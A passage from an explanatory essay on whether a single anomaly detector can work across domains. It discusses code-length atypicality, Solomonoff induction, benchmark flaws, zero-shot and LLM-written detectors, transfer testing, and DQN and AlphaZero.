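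They also calculated how much a model's test error can differ from its error on further data when a program chooses the model. Even if the program picks the best of 100 million candidates by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, there is a more than 99% probability that the winner's error on further data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. This supports the general idea behind Anodot's automatic model selection. But the calculation assumes that future data will come from the same source as the test data, and anomaly detectors are needed because sources change.

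#### What the reply leaves standing

Lattimore and Hutter made a more theoretical case for simplicity in 2011. Wolpert replied that they had assumed a distribution of problems that favours short programs, and then shown that some algorithms do better under it. Their result is consistent with his theorem. The two sides agree that a learner must assume something, but differ over how much one assumption can achieve. Goldblum and colleagues give good evidence that a preference for simplicity can achieve a lot, although they acknowledge that nobody can prove it will suit every dataset.

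Preferring the simplest rule also fails when the training data are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter imagine a learner that has to label the sixteen four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, where the true label is the first digit. If the learner is trained on only the first eight numbers, the simplest rule is that every label is 0, which is wrong for all of the other eight. A detector trained only on a shop's weekday data has the same problem on its first Saturday.

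### Detecting anomalies by code length

The link between simplicity and compression also leads to a very general definition of an anomaly. Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, call a sequence atypical if it takes fewer bits to encode by itself than with the best code for typical data. A code here is a way of writing data as bits so that someone else can recover the data exactly. The best code for a known source uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so common outcomes take fewer bits.

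Consider 100 tosses of a supposedly fair coin, 70 of which come up heads. Each result has a probability of one half and costs one bit, so the code for a fair coin needs 100 bits. A code for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time needs

100 × (0.7 log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 log₂(1/0.3)) ≈ 88.1 bits.

This comparison is not yet fair, because a person decoding the message would not know which bias to use. Stating the bias takes about ½ log₂ 100, or 3.3 bits. The message also needs a header to indicate that the usual code does not apply. If one sequence in 100 is atypical, the header takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The total is about 98 bits, so the sequence is only just atypical.

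| Heads in 100 tosses | Fair-coin code | Tosses in their own code | Bias | Header | Total on its own terms | Atypical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 7 | 110 | No |
| 60 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 7 | 107 | No |
| 70 | 100 | 88 | 3 | 7 | 98 | Yes |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 | Yes |

The header's length depends on how common the user expects atypical sequences to be. If the user expected fewer than about one in 370 sequences to be atypical, the header would be longer than the 8.5 bits that remain, and 70 heads would count as typical.

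#### Why improbability is not enough

Many detectors flag data that are improbable under their model of what is normal. This test cannot work on a whole sequence of fair coin tosses, because every sequence of 100 tosses has the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰, whether it is all heads or an irregular mixture of heads and tails. A detector using only this probability would have to flag every sequence or none. The code-length test flags 100 heads in a row because that sequence can be described much more briefly than by listing each toss.

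A program that measures only how far its data compress can miss a change in the source. Suppose a source of ones and zeros goes from producing ones a third of the time to producing them two thirds of the time. The best codes for the two kinds of data are equally long. To detect the change, the program has to encode the new data with both the old code and the new one and compare the lengths.

A statistician could have caught the 70 heads with an ordinary test for bias. Høst-Madsen and colleagues show that their method reduces to a standard test of this kind when the sequence length is fixed. The method is more useful when the program has to search a long stream for odd stretches of unknown length, because it scores short, extreme stretches and long, mild ones on the same scale.

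In such a search, the message also has to state how long the stretch is. For 100 tosses that adds about 6.6 bits, which brings the total for 70 heads to nearly 105, so the stretch would no longer be atypical. The extra bits are needed even though nobody is really sending a message. Høst-Madsen and colleagues proved that without them, every toss of a fair coin would belong to some atypical stretch with probability 1, because a program that can choose among endless stretches will always find one that looks biased.

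#### What the working version assumes

The definition does not specify how to encode a sequence "on its own terms". Høst-Madsen and colleagues used context tree weighting, a compression method that predicts each bit from the few bits before it. This method can find many kinds of pattern that nobody specified in advance. As far as anyone knows, it would find no pattern in the binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them.

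They tested the method by hiding other data in a record of 40,000 real coin tosses. It picked out the output of RANDU, a notoriously poor random number generator, and a sequence that recorded whether each word in a book was longer than the one before. It also found fragments of bacterial and viral DNA in human DNA, and a stretch of abnormal rhythm in a heart recording. These demonstrations cover only a handful of cases and don't include a count of false alarms over a large collection. The program was also too slow to find atypical stretches more than a few hundred symbols long.

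The heart recording shows how much information an encoding can discard. The researchers turned it into a string of ones and zeros by recording only whether each value was higher than the last. A heart that suddenly beat twice as fast could produce the same string as before if its small variations followed the same ups and downs, and no detector could then notice the change from the string alone.

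For measurements with decimal places, the designers have to make more of the choices themselves. Sabeti and Høst-Madsen (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, a companion paper on signals, point out that there is no universal code for real numbers. They try a set of general signal models and use whichever gives the shortest description, hoping that one is close to the truth. Anodot's engineers were in much the same position when they chose their model types.

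### The ideal detector, and why nobody can build it

In theory, letting the detector use any program as its description would remove these restrictions. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf worked out what such a detector would be. A randomness test picks out a small share of all possible sequences as suspiciously regular, such as those with far too many heads. At level m, that share can be at most 2⁻ᵐ. Martin-Löf showed that a single universal test can combine all the tests a computer could carry out, so any sequence that fails one of them badly enough also fails the universal test.

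For a fair coin, the universal test is based on Kolmogorov complexity. A sequence of n tosses fails at about level m if a program of about n − m bits can print it. Vitányi and Li (2008) explain in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a sequence that is random in this sense passes all effective tests, including those nobody has thought of yet. A general anomaly detector could not do better than the universal test.

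But no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every sequence. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all sequences in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. That second program might be only a few thousand bits long. This is a contradiction, because by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print that sequence.

The universal test therefore cannot be fully carried out, but a computer can do part of it by trying more and more programs. Finding a short one that prints the sequence proves that the sequence is not random. If the computer finds none, a short program may still exist, perhaps among those that have not finished running. The search would eventually detect every non-random sequence, but it could never confirm that a sequence is random.

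#### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff described the corresponding ideal for prediction in 1964. His method considers every program whose output begins with the data so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. As *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets it out, the weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1.

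In a simplified version of the shop example, only two programs fit the record of Saturdays. One takes 10 bits and predicts busy Saturdays forever, and the other takes 15 bits and predicts quiet ones from the ninth week. The first has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the second, so Solomonoff's method gives a busy ninth Saturday a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. The method still gives the second program some weight, and would switch to it quickly if the ninth Saturday were quiet.

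Solomonoff's predictions converge with probability 1 on the probabilities that govern the data, provided a computer could calculate those probabilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later used a weighting similar to Solomonoff's in a proposed measure of machine intelligence.

Even this ideal depends on assumptions, including the choice of programming language, which determines which programs are short. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice, but eight Saturdays are too few to count on that. A bad enough language could make "quiet from the ninth week" the shorter program.

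Another assumption is that the source is computable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that this assumption covers essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), more cautiously regards it as a claim about nature that is hard to evaluate.

Solomonoff's method is also impossible to carry out in full. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never know how close it has come. A clever shortcut would not solve this. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The argument runs as follows:

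1. Take any predictor that a computer can run, and have it calculate the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 as the first bit.
2. Make the first bit whichever of the two got the lower probability, or either one if they tie.
3. Do the same for the second bit, the third and so on.

A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor and picking a bit. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. Numenta's claim that HTM could learn any pattern is therefore false if taken literally, as the same claim would be for any other program. This matters little in practice, since Putnam's sequence is contrived and a server is unlikely to produce it. It is more useful to ask which ordinary patterns a detector will miss.

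### Finding the assumptions of a working detector

Some of a detector's assumptions are visible in its design. HTM's encoder determines which readings count as similar, and Anodot's list of model types limits the shapes it can treat as normal. The documentation may leave out others, or the seller may not have noticed them. A buyer can look for these by changing the data in a known way and running the detector again. If the alerts stay the same, the detector ignores whatever the buyer changed.

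| Change to the data | What the detector assumes if its alerts stay the same |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the past readings | The order of past events does not matter |
| Multiply every reading by ten | Only relative size matters |
| Move every time stamp by five hours | The time of day does not matter |
| Replace each reading with "up" or "down" | The size of a change does not matter |

The simple detector that flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average would pass the first test, flagging the same values after shuffling, because shuffling changes neither the average nor the standard deviation. Because it ignores the time of day, it would not flag a shop's usual midday takings if they came in at three in the morning. An assumption is a fault only if it is false of the user's data, and ignoring the time of day may be right for some data, such as the weights of packets on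 a production line.

The buyer should also ask which period the detector learned from and what expected anomaly rate it uses. In the coin example, that rate determined whether 70 heads counted as an anomaly.

### Structure and importance

Høst-Madsen and colleagues wanted to find data that are interesting as well as rare, and they propose measuring how interesting a sequence is by the number of bits saved. This number is a good measure of how much structure the usual model has missed, but it doesn't measure whether that structure matters to anyone.

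They give the example of a gambler whose long run of wins could be due to fraud or luck. The sequence is atypical either way, and they argue that casino security would want to look at it. That is reasonable for a casino, which has staff to investigate and money at stake. But the same 70 heads would save the same number of bits if nothing were at stake.

Ranking anomalies by bits saved does not solve the problem. Before overhead, a stretch of 1,000 tosses with 60% heads saves about 29 bits and a run of 20 heads saves 20, so the longer stretch ranks first. It might matter more if someone has been using a slightly bent coin for months, but the run of heads might matter more if someone has just swapped in a two-headed coin. The tosses do not show which of these the user should worry about.

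Even an ideal detector would lack this information, so more computing power would not help. Vitányi and Li make a similar point about paintings, where the relevant information may be the scene, the brush strokes or some finer detail, "depending on what we are interested in". A program that found every regularity in the canvas would still need a user to specify whether the goal was to identify the sitter or detect a forgery.

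## Measuring how widely a general detector works

Nobody can prove that a detector's assumptions will suit every field, so a claim that it works widely has to rest on tests. Researchers run the detector on data in which people have already marked the real anomalies, then measure how well its scores agree with the marks. The result depends on which data they chose and how they ran the test, as well as on the detector.

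### What a fair test needs

The test data should come from many unrelated domains. Ten sets of server data would mostly show that a detector works on servers. The testers should also fix the detector's settings in advance, because an engineer who adjusts them for each dataset supplies some of the skill.

If the detector learns from a collection of datasets before the test, the testers should hold out whole domains. For example, they might train it on sales and server data and test it on heart recordings. Training on some heart recordings and testing on others would only show that the detector works on new patients.

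Evaluators should run an old, simple method on the same test as the general detector. Crude rules can find many anomalies, so a high score means little without this comparison.

Finally, the testers should publish the result for each domain as well as the average. Suppose a detector scores 0.95 in nine domains and 0.50 in a tenth, on a scale where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Its average is still 0.905, but it is useless to a customer who needs it for the tenth domain.

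### How the scores work

Most detectors score each reading by how suspicious it is, and the user chooses the threshold that triggers an alert. Researchers usually compare detectors by how they rank the readings, so they don't have to choose a threshold.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen anomaly as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal reading. Suppose a shop has ten hours of takings, two of which contain faults, and a detector ranks the faulty hours as the first and fourth most suspicious. Two faulty hours and eight normal hours make 16 pairs. The first faulty hour outranks all eight normal hours and the second outranks six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

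Precision is the share of alerts that flag real anomalies, and recall is the share of real anomalies that get an alert. If the shop investigates only the top hour, its precision is 1 and its recall is ½. To catch both faults, it has to investigate the top four hours, and precision falls to ½. A common summary of the precision-recall curve averages the precision at each real anomaly, which here gives (1 + ½)/2, or 0.75.

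The two scores can differ widely when anomalies are rare, as the second case in this table shows.

| | 10 hours, faults ranked 1st and 4th | 1,000 hours, faults ranked 10th and 20th |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.986 |
| Average precision | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Hours to check to catch both faults | 4 | 20 |

The second detector has the better AUROC, but nine out of ten of its alerts are false. Its average precision is still far better than guessing, which would score about 0.01. In a large dataset, the average precision of guessing is roughly the share of readings that are anomalous, so a score that is poor for one dataset may be good for another.

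Time series need a further adjustment, because an anomaly can last for hours and people disagree about exactly when it began. The VUS-PR measure gives partial credit for alerts within a margin around a marked anomaly. It calculates the area under the precision-recall curve for many margin widths and combines the results. Researchers often multiply all these scores by 100.

### Faults in the early benchmarks

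Numenta released the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark in 2015. It has 58 time series from sources such as web services, road traffic and industrial facilities, and its scoring rule gives more credit for early alerts. It was a reasonable first attempt to test detectors on streams from different fields.

Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that this benchmark and several other popular ones were "creating the illusion of progress". They found incorrect labels and anomalies so obvious that a single line of code could detect them. In some series anomalies were unrealistically common, and in others they tended to come near the end, so a program could score well by favouring late readings. Their replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has 250 series, each with one anomaly.

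Researchers now often use TSB-AD, a 2024 collection whose curators removed series with wrong labels, biases or too little context. They kept only 28 of Numenta's 58 series, according to the list in *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Some doubtful labels probably remain. Yoon and colleagues looked at series on which two of their models had failed and found that the marked anomaly often looked normal and that unmarked stretches looked odd. Developers have an interest in blaming the labels, but the paper includes examples that anyone can inspect.

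How a detector is run also affects its score. Many detectors are reconstruction models, which learn to compress and rebuild short windows of normal data and then flag whatever they rebuild badly. Testers usually cut a series into separate windows, so the model rebuilds each reading once. They can instead slide the window along one step at a time, so the model rebuilds most readings many times in different surroundings, and average the errors. Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia (2026), in *Disjoint or Overlapping?*, found that overlapping windows improved every model they tried on TSB-AD. The average gain was as high as 28% for some models, and the choice of windows could change how the methods ranked. A lead of a few points in a published table may therefore be due to the choice of windows rather than the detector.

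### No overall winner on 57 datasets

ADBench is a benchmark for tables of data with no time order. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) used it to test 30 algorithms on 57 datasets from fields including medicine, finance and speech recognition. They trained each algorithm on 70% of each dataset, tested it on the rest, and kept the default settings throughout.

Fourteen of the algorithms were unsupervised, meaning they learned without labels. None of them was statistically better than the rest, and some of the neural networks did worse than older, simpler methods. All 14 could run on all 57 datasets, which is a much weaker property than being accurate on all of them, but it would let a seller truthfully describe any of the 14 as working in every domain.

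To find out why no method won, Han and colleagues made artificial anomalies of known kinds. A local anomaly is out of place only among its near neighbours, while a global anomaly is far from everything. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the areas around a point and its neighbours are, worked best for local anomalies. It did poorly on anomalies that formed a cluster of their own. K-nearest neighbours (kNN), which measures the distance from a point to its k-th closest neighbour, worked best for global anomalies. Each method did well when the data fit its assumption about anomalies.

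Unsupervised methods also rely on anomalies being rare. When the researchers copied each anomaly until it appeared six times, the median AUROC of these methods fell by about 16%.

On these datasets, most of the methods designed to learn from partial labels beat the best unsupervised method when given labels for just 1% of the anomalies. A little information about the particular domain helped more than choosing the best general algorithm.

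### Detectors trained on invented data

If no algorithm performs best on every dataset, the user has to choose one, and there is no good way to choose without labels. Some researchers have tried to remove the need to choose with foundation models that work zero-shot, meaning without further training on a new dataset.

Shen, Wen and Akoglu (2024), in *FoMo-0D*, built the first one for tables. The user gives FoMo-0D some normal rows and a new row, and the network returns the probability that the new row is an outlier. Real tables with marked outliers are scarce, so the researchers trained it entirely on tables that a program had invented:

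1. The program chooses up to 100 columns and up to five clusters, and places the clusters at random.
2. It draws normal points from the clusters and keeps those in the most typical 90%.
3. It makes outliers by increasing the spread of the clusters fivefold in some of the columns and keeping points that fall outside the normal region.
4. The network receives some of the normal points and has to say which of the remaining points are outliers. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its errors.

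The network trained on 1.6 million of these tables. It was given no rule that outliers lie far from clusters, but they did in every table. kNN has an assumption of this sort built into its algorithm, whereas FoMo-0D's comes from the program that generates its training data. A buyer who wants to know what such a detector assumes should therefore ask how its training tables were generated.

On the ADBench datasets, FoMo-0D beat most of the 26 detectors that Shen and colleagues compared it with. It was significantly worse than the best detector, DTE-NP, and not significantly different from kNN, which came second. It did better on tables with no more than 100 columns, like those it was trained on, where no other detector was significantly better. FoMo-0D is convenient because it needs no tuning, but it was no more accurate than kNN, which an engineer can write in a few lines of code.

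#### What the generator leaves out

In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve FoMo-0D by training on more varied data. They added two kinds of table. In one, some columns cause others, and the outliers break a causal link. In the other, columns vary together in a set way, and the outliers break that pattern. They first trained a separate network on each kind of table and tested each network on every kind. The table gives some of the AUROC results.

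| Detector | Tested on clusters | Tested on causal links | Tested on columns that vary together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on clusters | 0.941 | 0.979 | 0.862 |
| Network trained on causal links | 0.760 | 0.981 | 0.785 |
| Network trained on columns that vary together | 0.748 | 0.759 | 0.994 |
| kNN | 0.864 | 0.980 | 0.849 |

On each kind of data in the table, the network trained on that kind scored highest. On other kinds, the networks often did worse than kNN, which had no prior training. For example, the network trained on data whose columns vary together was almost perfect on that kind and mediocre on the others.

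Mixing all the kinds of data at first lowered the average score on ADBench from 0.920 to 0.898, apparently because the new kinds of table dominated training and the network learned less about clusters. Ding and colleagues then added a procedure that keeps choosing whichever kind of table the network can currently learn most from, and the score rose to 0.926.

Their final detector, OutFormer, is also larger and averages its answers over many samples of the data. Their test of it on 1,503 datasets is one of the broadest of any detector. The datasets were the 57 from ADBench, 690 real tables whose descriptions mentioned things like fraud or failure, and 756 they made from classification datasets by treating one class as normal and the others as outliers. The last group is a less convincing test of anomaly detection, because an "outlier" there may be ordinary, such as a second species in a table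 of plants.

OutFormer tied for first place by AUROC with DTE-NP, kNN and an adapted version of TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. It beat kNN on 45% of the datasets, tied on 14% and lost on 41%. It was significantly better than every rival by precision and recall. Ding and colleagues also describe it as significantly better than all rivals on ADBench by AUROC, but their p-values against the closest three are between 0.06 and 0.12, above their significance threshold of 0.05.

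OutFormer is a real improvement, particularly for users who care about false alarms. But doing well on 1,500 datasets isn't a sign that AGI is near, because kNN does almost as well. kNN is a rule about distances, which can be useful in very many domains without having any other ability.

### Leaving out a whole domain

New datasets do not always come from new domains. Yoon and colleagues ran a stricter test with MOMEMTO, a time-series detector built on the foundation model MOMENT. They sorted 350 series from TSB-AD into 32 domains. They then trained the detector on 31 domains and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had left out each domain once.

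MOMENT detects anomalies by reconstructing data and flagging what it reconstructs poorly. Its breadth weakens this method, because it reconstructs unfamiliar data so well that it also reconstructs many anomalies well. When the researchers shifted a familiar curve up to a level that the model had never seen in training, MOMENT often still reproduced it with little error and so missed the change. MOMEMTO adds a memory of typical normal patterns, which pulls each reconstruction back towards normal and makes the error larger when something has changed.

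| Scores out of 100 | Area under precision-recall curve | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MOMENT, tested domain left out | 29.7 | 69.6 |
| MOMEMTO, tested domain left out | 34.5 | 72.2 |
| MOMEMTO, all domains in training | 36.4 | 74.8 |

When the researchers left the tested domain out of training, MOMEMTO's first score fell by only about two points and its second by less than three. This is good evidence that its performance does not depend on earlier training in the tested domain, with two reservations. The researchers defined a domain as a field within one source dataset, so when they left out one set of medical recordings, those from other datasets stayed in the training data. They also left out domains only from their own training. MOMENT had already been trained on a large mixed collection of time series, which may have included similar data.

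This test also included no simple methods, though the main comparison, in which the detectors could train on the domains they were tested on, did. One was Isolation Forest, a 2008 method that cuts the data at random and flags points that take only a few cuts to separate from the rest. It scored 33.0 for precision and recall, not far below MOMEMTO's 34.5 on unseen domains. On VUS-PR it scored 36.1, second only to MOMEMTO's 37.6. Two much more elaborate neural networks, Anomaly Transformer and MEMTO, had an AUROC of about 50, the score expected from chance.

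### When a good average hides failures

Factories inspect photographs of their products for defects, and recent models can attempt this without examples of the product. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) tested one such model, Clef-flash, which answers a question about an image by giving a probability for each possible answer. For each photograph, the model received the product's name and a question asking whether the product had a visible defect, but no picture of a defect-free item for comparison.

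On MVTec AD, a standard set of 15 kinds of product, Clef-flash averaged an AUROC of 0.924, but it scored 0.517 on pills, close to chance. On a newer set, MVTec AD 2, it averaged 0.668, and for five of the eight products Lee could not show that it did better than guessing. The MVTec AD photographs may have been in the model's training data, which the vendor has not published. A check found no evidence of this, but Lee considers the check weak.

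Clef-flash also had trouble with logical anomalies, in which each part looks fine but the combination is wrong, as when a pack has one item too many. Its AUROC for these was 0.466. This rose to 0.705 when Lee added one sentence describing what a normal product contains, but someone who knew the product had to write that sentence.

A detector with a high AUROC isn't ready to use until someone decides when it should raise an alert. With its default setting, Clef-flash caught only 44% of the defects in MVTec AD. Lee raised this to 71%, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of good items, by choosing a better setting. This required thirty photographs of normal items, so the detector was no longer working without examples.

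### Detectors written by a language model

In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a simple detector that flagged values far from the average and let it edit the program about 100 times in one hour. After each edit, a fixed test program inserted artificial anomalies into part of the training data and scored how well the detector found them. The anomalies included frozen sensors, bursts of noise and mistimed cycles. Claude could see all the earlier attempts and their scores, but no real anomaly labels. The version with the best score became the final detector.

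Claude wrote one detector for single streams and another for groups of related streams, in separate sessions. The single-stream detector slides a window along the stream and calculates 19 numbers that mostly describe how the window's energy divides between fast and slow rhythms. It then measures how unusual this combination is compared with normal windows, and repeats this for several window lengths. If a heart began to beat twice as fast, energy would move from slower rhythms to faster ones, so the detector could detect the change even if every reading stayed within its usual range.

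Berghaus tested both detectors on 16 families of data from TSB-AD. On VUS-PR, Claude's detectors came first in nine families. Time-RCD, a foundation model trained on artificial anomalies, was next with three. Claude's detectors also had the most first places on the other three measures. The table shows how much the VUS-PR results varied between families.

| Family | Claude's detector | Time-RCD | Best of the other detectors |
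|---|---|---|---|
| WSD (web services) | 60.9 | 30.0 | 25 or less |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 40.5 | 23.4 | 31.6 |
| Yahoo (mostly web traffic) | 75.2 | 87.9 | 41.4 |
| SMD (servers) | 36.0 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Stock (share trading) | 66.7 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 30.1 | 18.5 | 47.4 |

Counting first places overstates the lead of Claude's detector. Across the 11 single-stream families, it averaged 53.9 on VUS-PR, and Time-RCD averaged 50.6. Both averaged 45.8 on the ordinary F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one alert level. For F1, the test program used the labels to find the best alert level for each detector, which a real user could not do.

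Results were mixed on TAB, a second and larger benchmark. Claude's detector for groups of streams came first on four of the five measures. For single streams, KMeans, an old clustering method, did better on precision. The main TSB-AD comparison had not included it. The choice of test also matters for other simple methods. Isolation Forest came second on VUS-PR in the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, but it was not among the top three on the same measure in any of Berghaus's 16 families. The two studies selected different series and used different procedures.

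#### Where the generality lies

Claude's detectors are short programs that run on a single processor core. Both are narrow systems, because they must learn from scratch what is normal in each new series and produce only anomaly scores. The general abilities in this experiment belong to Claude. It could read a program, think of a change, interpret the result and try again, and it can also do many kinds of work unrelated to anomalies.

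The results depended on the particular program Claude wrote. When Berghaus kept the method of comparison but replaced the 19 numbers with catch22, a standard set of 22 measurements for time series, the VUS-PR score fell from 53.9 to 28.4. Under the same conditions, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra wrote a slightly better detector than Claude's for the groups of streams in TSB-AD and a much worse one for single streams. Each model had only one session for each type of data, so some of that difference could be luck.

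Berghaus also wrote the instructions, which asked for a short program built on a single principle, and provided the test program and the artificial anomalies. As with FoMo-0D, many of the assumptions are in the program that generates the anomalies, and Berghaus warns that the detectors may miss kinds of anomaly it does not produce. Even so, designing a new detector used to be specialist work, and Claude did it in an hour on a $20 subscription. This is better evidence about the abilities of language models than about those of anomaly detectors.

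Language models have been much less successful when researchers ask them to find the anomalies directly. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, deliberately caused failures in a cloud storage system and recorded 171 measurements every minute. They gave five language models the resulting 215 sets of series as graphs, summary statistics or written descriptions. Most of the models reported an anomaly every time, even when the system was running normally. The best model correctly named an affected measurement in only 4% of cases.

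None of the eighteen conventional detectors evaluated on the detection part of the same test was best for every kind of failure. Neural networks trained on normal runs were better at detecting the faint effects of a single failed disk, while a clustering method was better when a whole server failed and most measurements moved outside the ranges in the networks' training data. Three of the strongest detectors were hardly better than chance at identifying which measurements a failure had affected, so an engineer would still have had to find the broken part.

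The two experiments used different data and different models, so they are not a controlled comparison between writing a detector and acting as one. Stanzione and colleagues also allowed each language model only one reply, so the models could not write, run and correct a program, as Claude did to produce its detectors.

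## Checking whether learning carries over from one domain to another

A detector can score well in fifty domains even if what it learns in one never helps it in another. Testers usually train a separate copy on each dataset, so a benchmark average cannot show whether the detector benefits from each new domain, and testing that requires a different kind of experiment.

### The transfer test

To test for transfer from domain A to domain B, researchers make two copies of a learner. They train one on A and leave the other fresh, with its internal numbers at their starting values. They then train both on the same data from B and compare their progress. The transfer after n examples from B is

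T(n) = S_A(n) − S_0(n)

where S_A(n) is the score on B of the copy that trained on A, and S_0(n) is the fresh copy's score. If T is positive, training on A helped. If T is negative, the learner would have done better without it, which researchers call negative transfer. Setting n to zero measures whether training on A improves B without any practice in B.

Another measure is the fractional reduction in the number of examples needed to reach a given score. If the fresh copy needs N_0 examples and the other copy needs N_A, the reduction is 1 − N_A/N_0.

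Suppose a hospital compares three copies of a detector for monitoring a new patient's heartbeat. It scores each copy by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Hours of the patient's data | Fresh copy | Trained first on shop takings | Trained first on other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

After one hour, the transfer from shop takings is 0.55 − 0.60, or −0.05, perhaps because that copy is still fitted to the daily pattern of a shop. The transfer from other patients is +0.20, and the copy trained on those patients reaches 0.80 in one hour instead of ten, which is 90% less time. After 100 hours the three copies are almost equal, so a tester who checked only the final scores would miss both effects.

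The gain from other patients is useful, but it is transfer within one domain. A claim about general intelligence needs evidence of gains from distant domains, so a good test includes earlier training from both the same domain and a distant one. Testers should also measure performance on A again, because a system that forgets the shop task while learning the heartbeat task is replacing one ability with another.

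Negative transfer also happens between domains that look alike. In *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (2018), an agent trained on five text games and then on a sixth. In most cases, it did slightly worse than when it trained on only one game.

Engineers can reuse a learner's design, its settings or the trained network, but only the trained network can carry over anything the system has learned.

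### DQN: 49 games and 49 networks

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1980s home console. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, describes how it works. The network takes in the last four frames of the game and calculates a number, Q, for each possible action, which estimates how much reward will follow if the program takes that action and then plays as well as it can. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes picks one at random to explore.

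After each action, training moves the estimate towards a target:

r + γ × (the highest Q on the next screen)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, and γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. If a shot earns 1 point and the best action on the next screen has a Q of 10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10, or 10.9. Repeating this many times spreads the value of a good shot back to the moves that set it up.

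DQN stores its last million experiences and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from reliably. It also calculates its training targets with an older copy of the network, so that the targets don't change every time the network is updated.

DeepMind's DQN used the same design and settings for 49 games. The researchers chose the settings by testing them on five of the games and kept them unchanged for the other 44. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games and scored more than 75% of a professional game tester's score on 29.

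"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" trained a separate DQN network for each Atari game. Each network played for the equivalent of 38 days, while the human tester practised each game for about two hours. The tester could draw on a lifetime of experience with moving objects and other games, whereas each network started from scratch.

A network trained for one game could not play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). It might still have learned a second game faster than an untrained network, but Mnih and colleagues did not test this. In 2016, DQN co-author Andrei Rusu and colleagues tried to transfer learning between randomly chosen Atari games and found it difficult because the games differ so much in appearance, controls and strategy.

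### What AlphaZero started with

AlphaZero could not carry learning from one game to another either. Its chess instance trained on 44 million games of self-play, and its Go instance started its own 21 million games with random parameters. The two instances shared only what DeepMind's engineers had built into both.

DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats the abilities of any person or machine as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three.

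By this standard AlphaZero and its Go-playing predecessors started with a lot:

- The programmers supplied the rules, which the program used to work out the position after each possible move.
- They also wrote the tree search, which explores moves and replies. Training improved the network that guides the search, but the search itself was not learned.
- The network used convolution, which lets it recognise the same local pattern anywhere on the board.
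- The inputs and outputs followed the layout of the board and the way the pieces move.

Silver and colleagues list most of this themselves. For example, their chess network chooses from a list of 4,672 possible moves that would be useless for Go. The list has 73 kinds of move for each of the 64 starting squares, including 56 along a queen's straight and diagonal lines and eight knight's jumps.

Marcus considered DQN closer to a blank slate than AlphaZero, because it had no rules, no game-specific inputs beyond the screen and score, and no tree search. He suspected, without an experiment to confirm it, that DQN would have failed at Go. If so, AlphaZero's strength came partly from its extra structure.

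Marcus was right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate. DeepMind's more careful claim, that AlphaZero had no domain knowledge except the rules, is more accurate, since nobody told it which openings were good or what a piece was worth. But its built-in search limits where the method can be used, because the search needs exact rules and cannot run where nobody can write them down. Marcus expected the method to work for other two-player games with nothing hidden, and to work less well the further a problem was from those.

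A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board or try to lose on purpose, and can use some of the same habits of thought in another game. Marcus thought AlphaZero might need to retrain from scratch for either change to Go, and he saw no evidence that it could carry anything from one game to another.

#### MuZero learns its own model

DeepMind's next program removed the rules from the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, which plans with three learned functions:

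1. One turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
2. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and the expected reward.
3. The last takes a hidden state and returns promising moves and an estimate of how the game will go.

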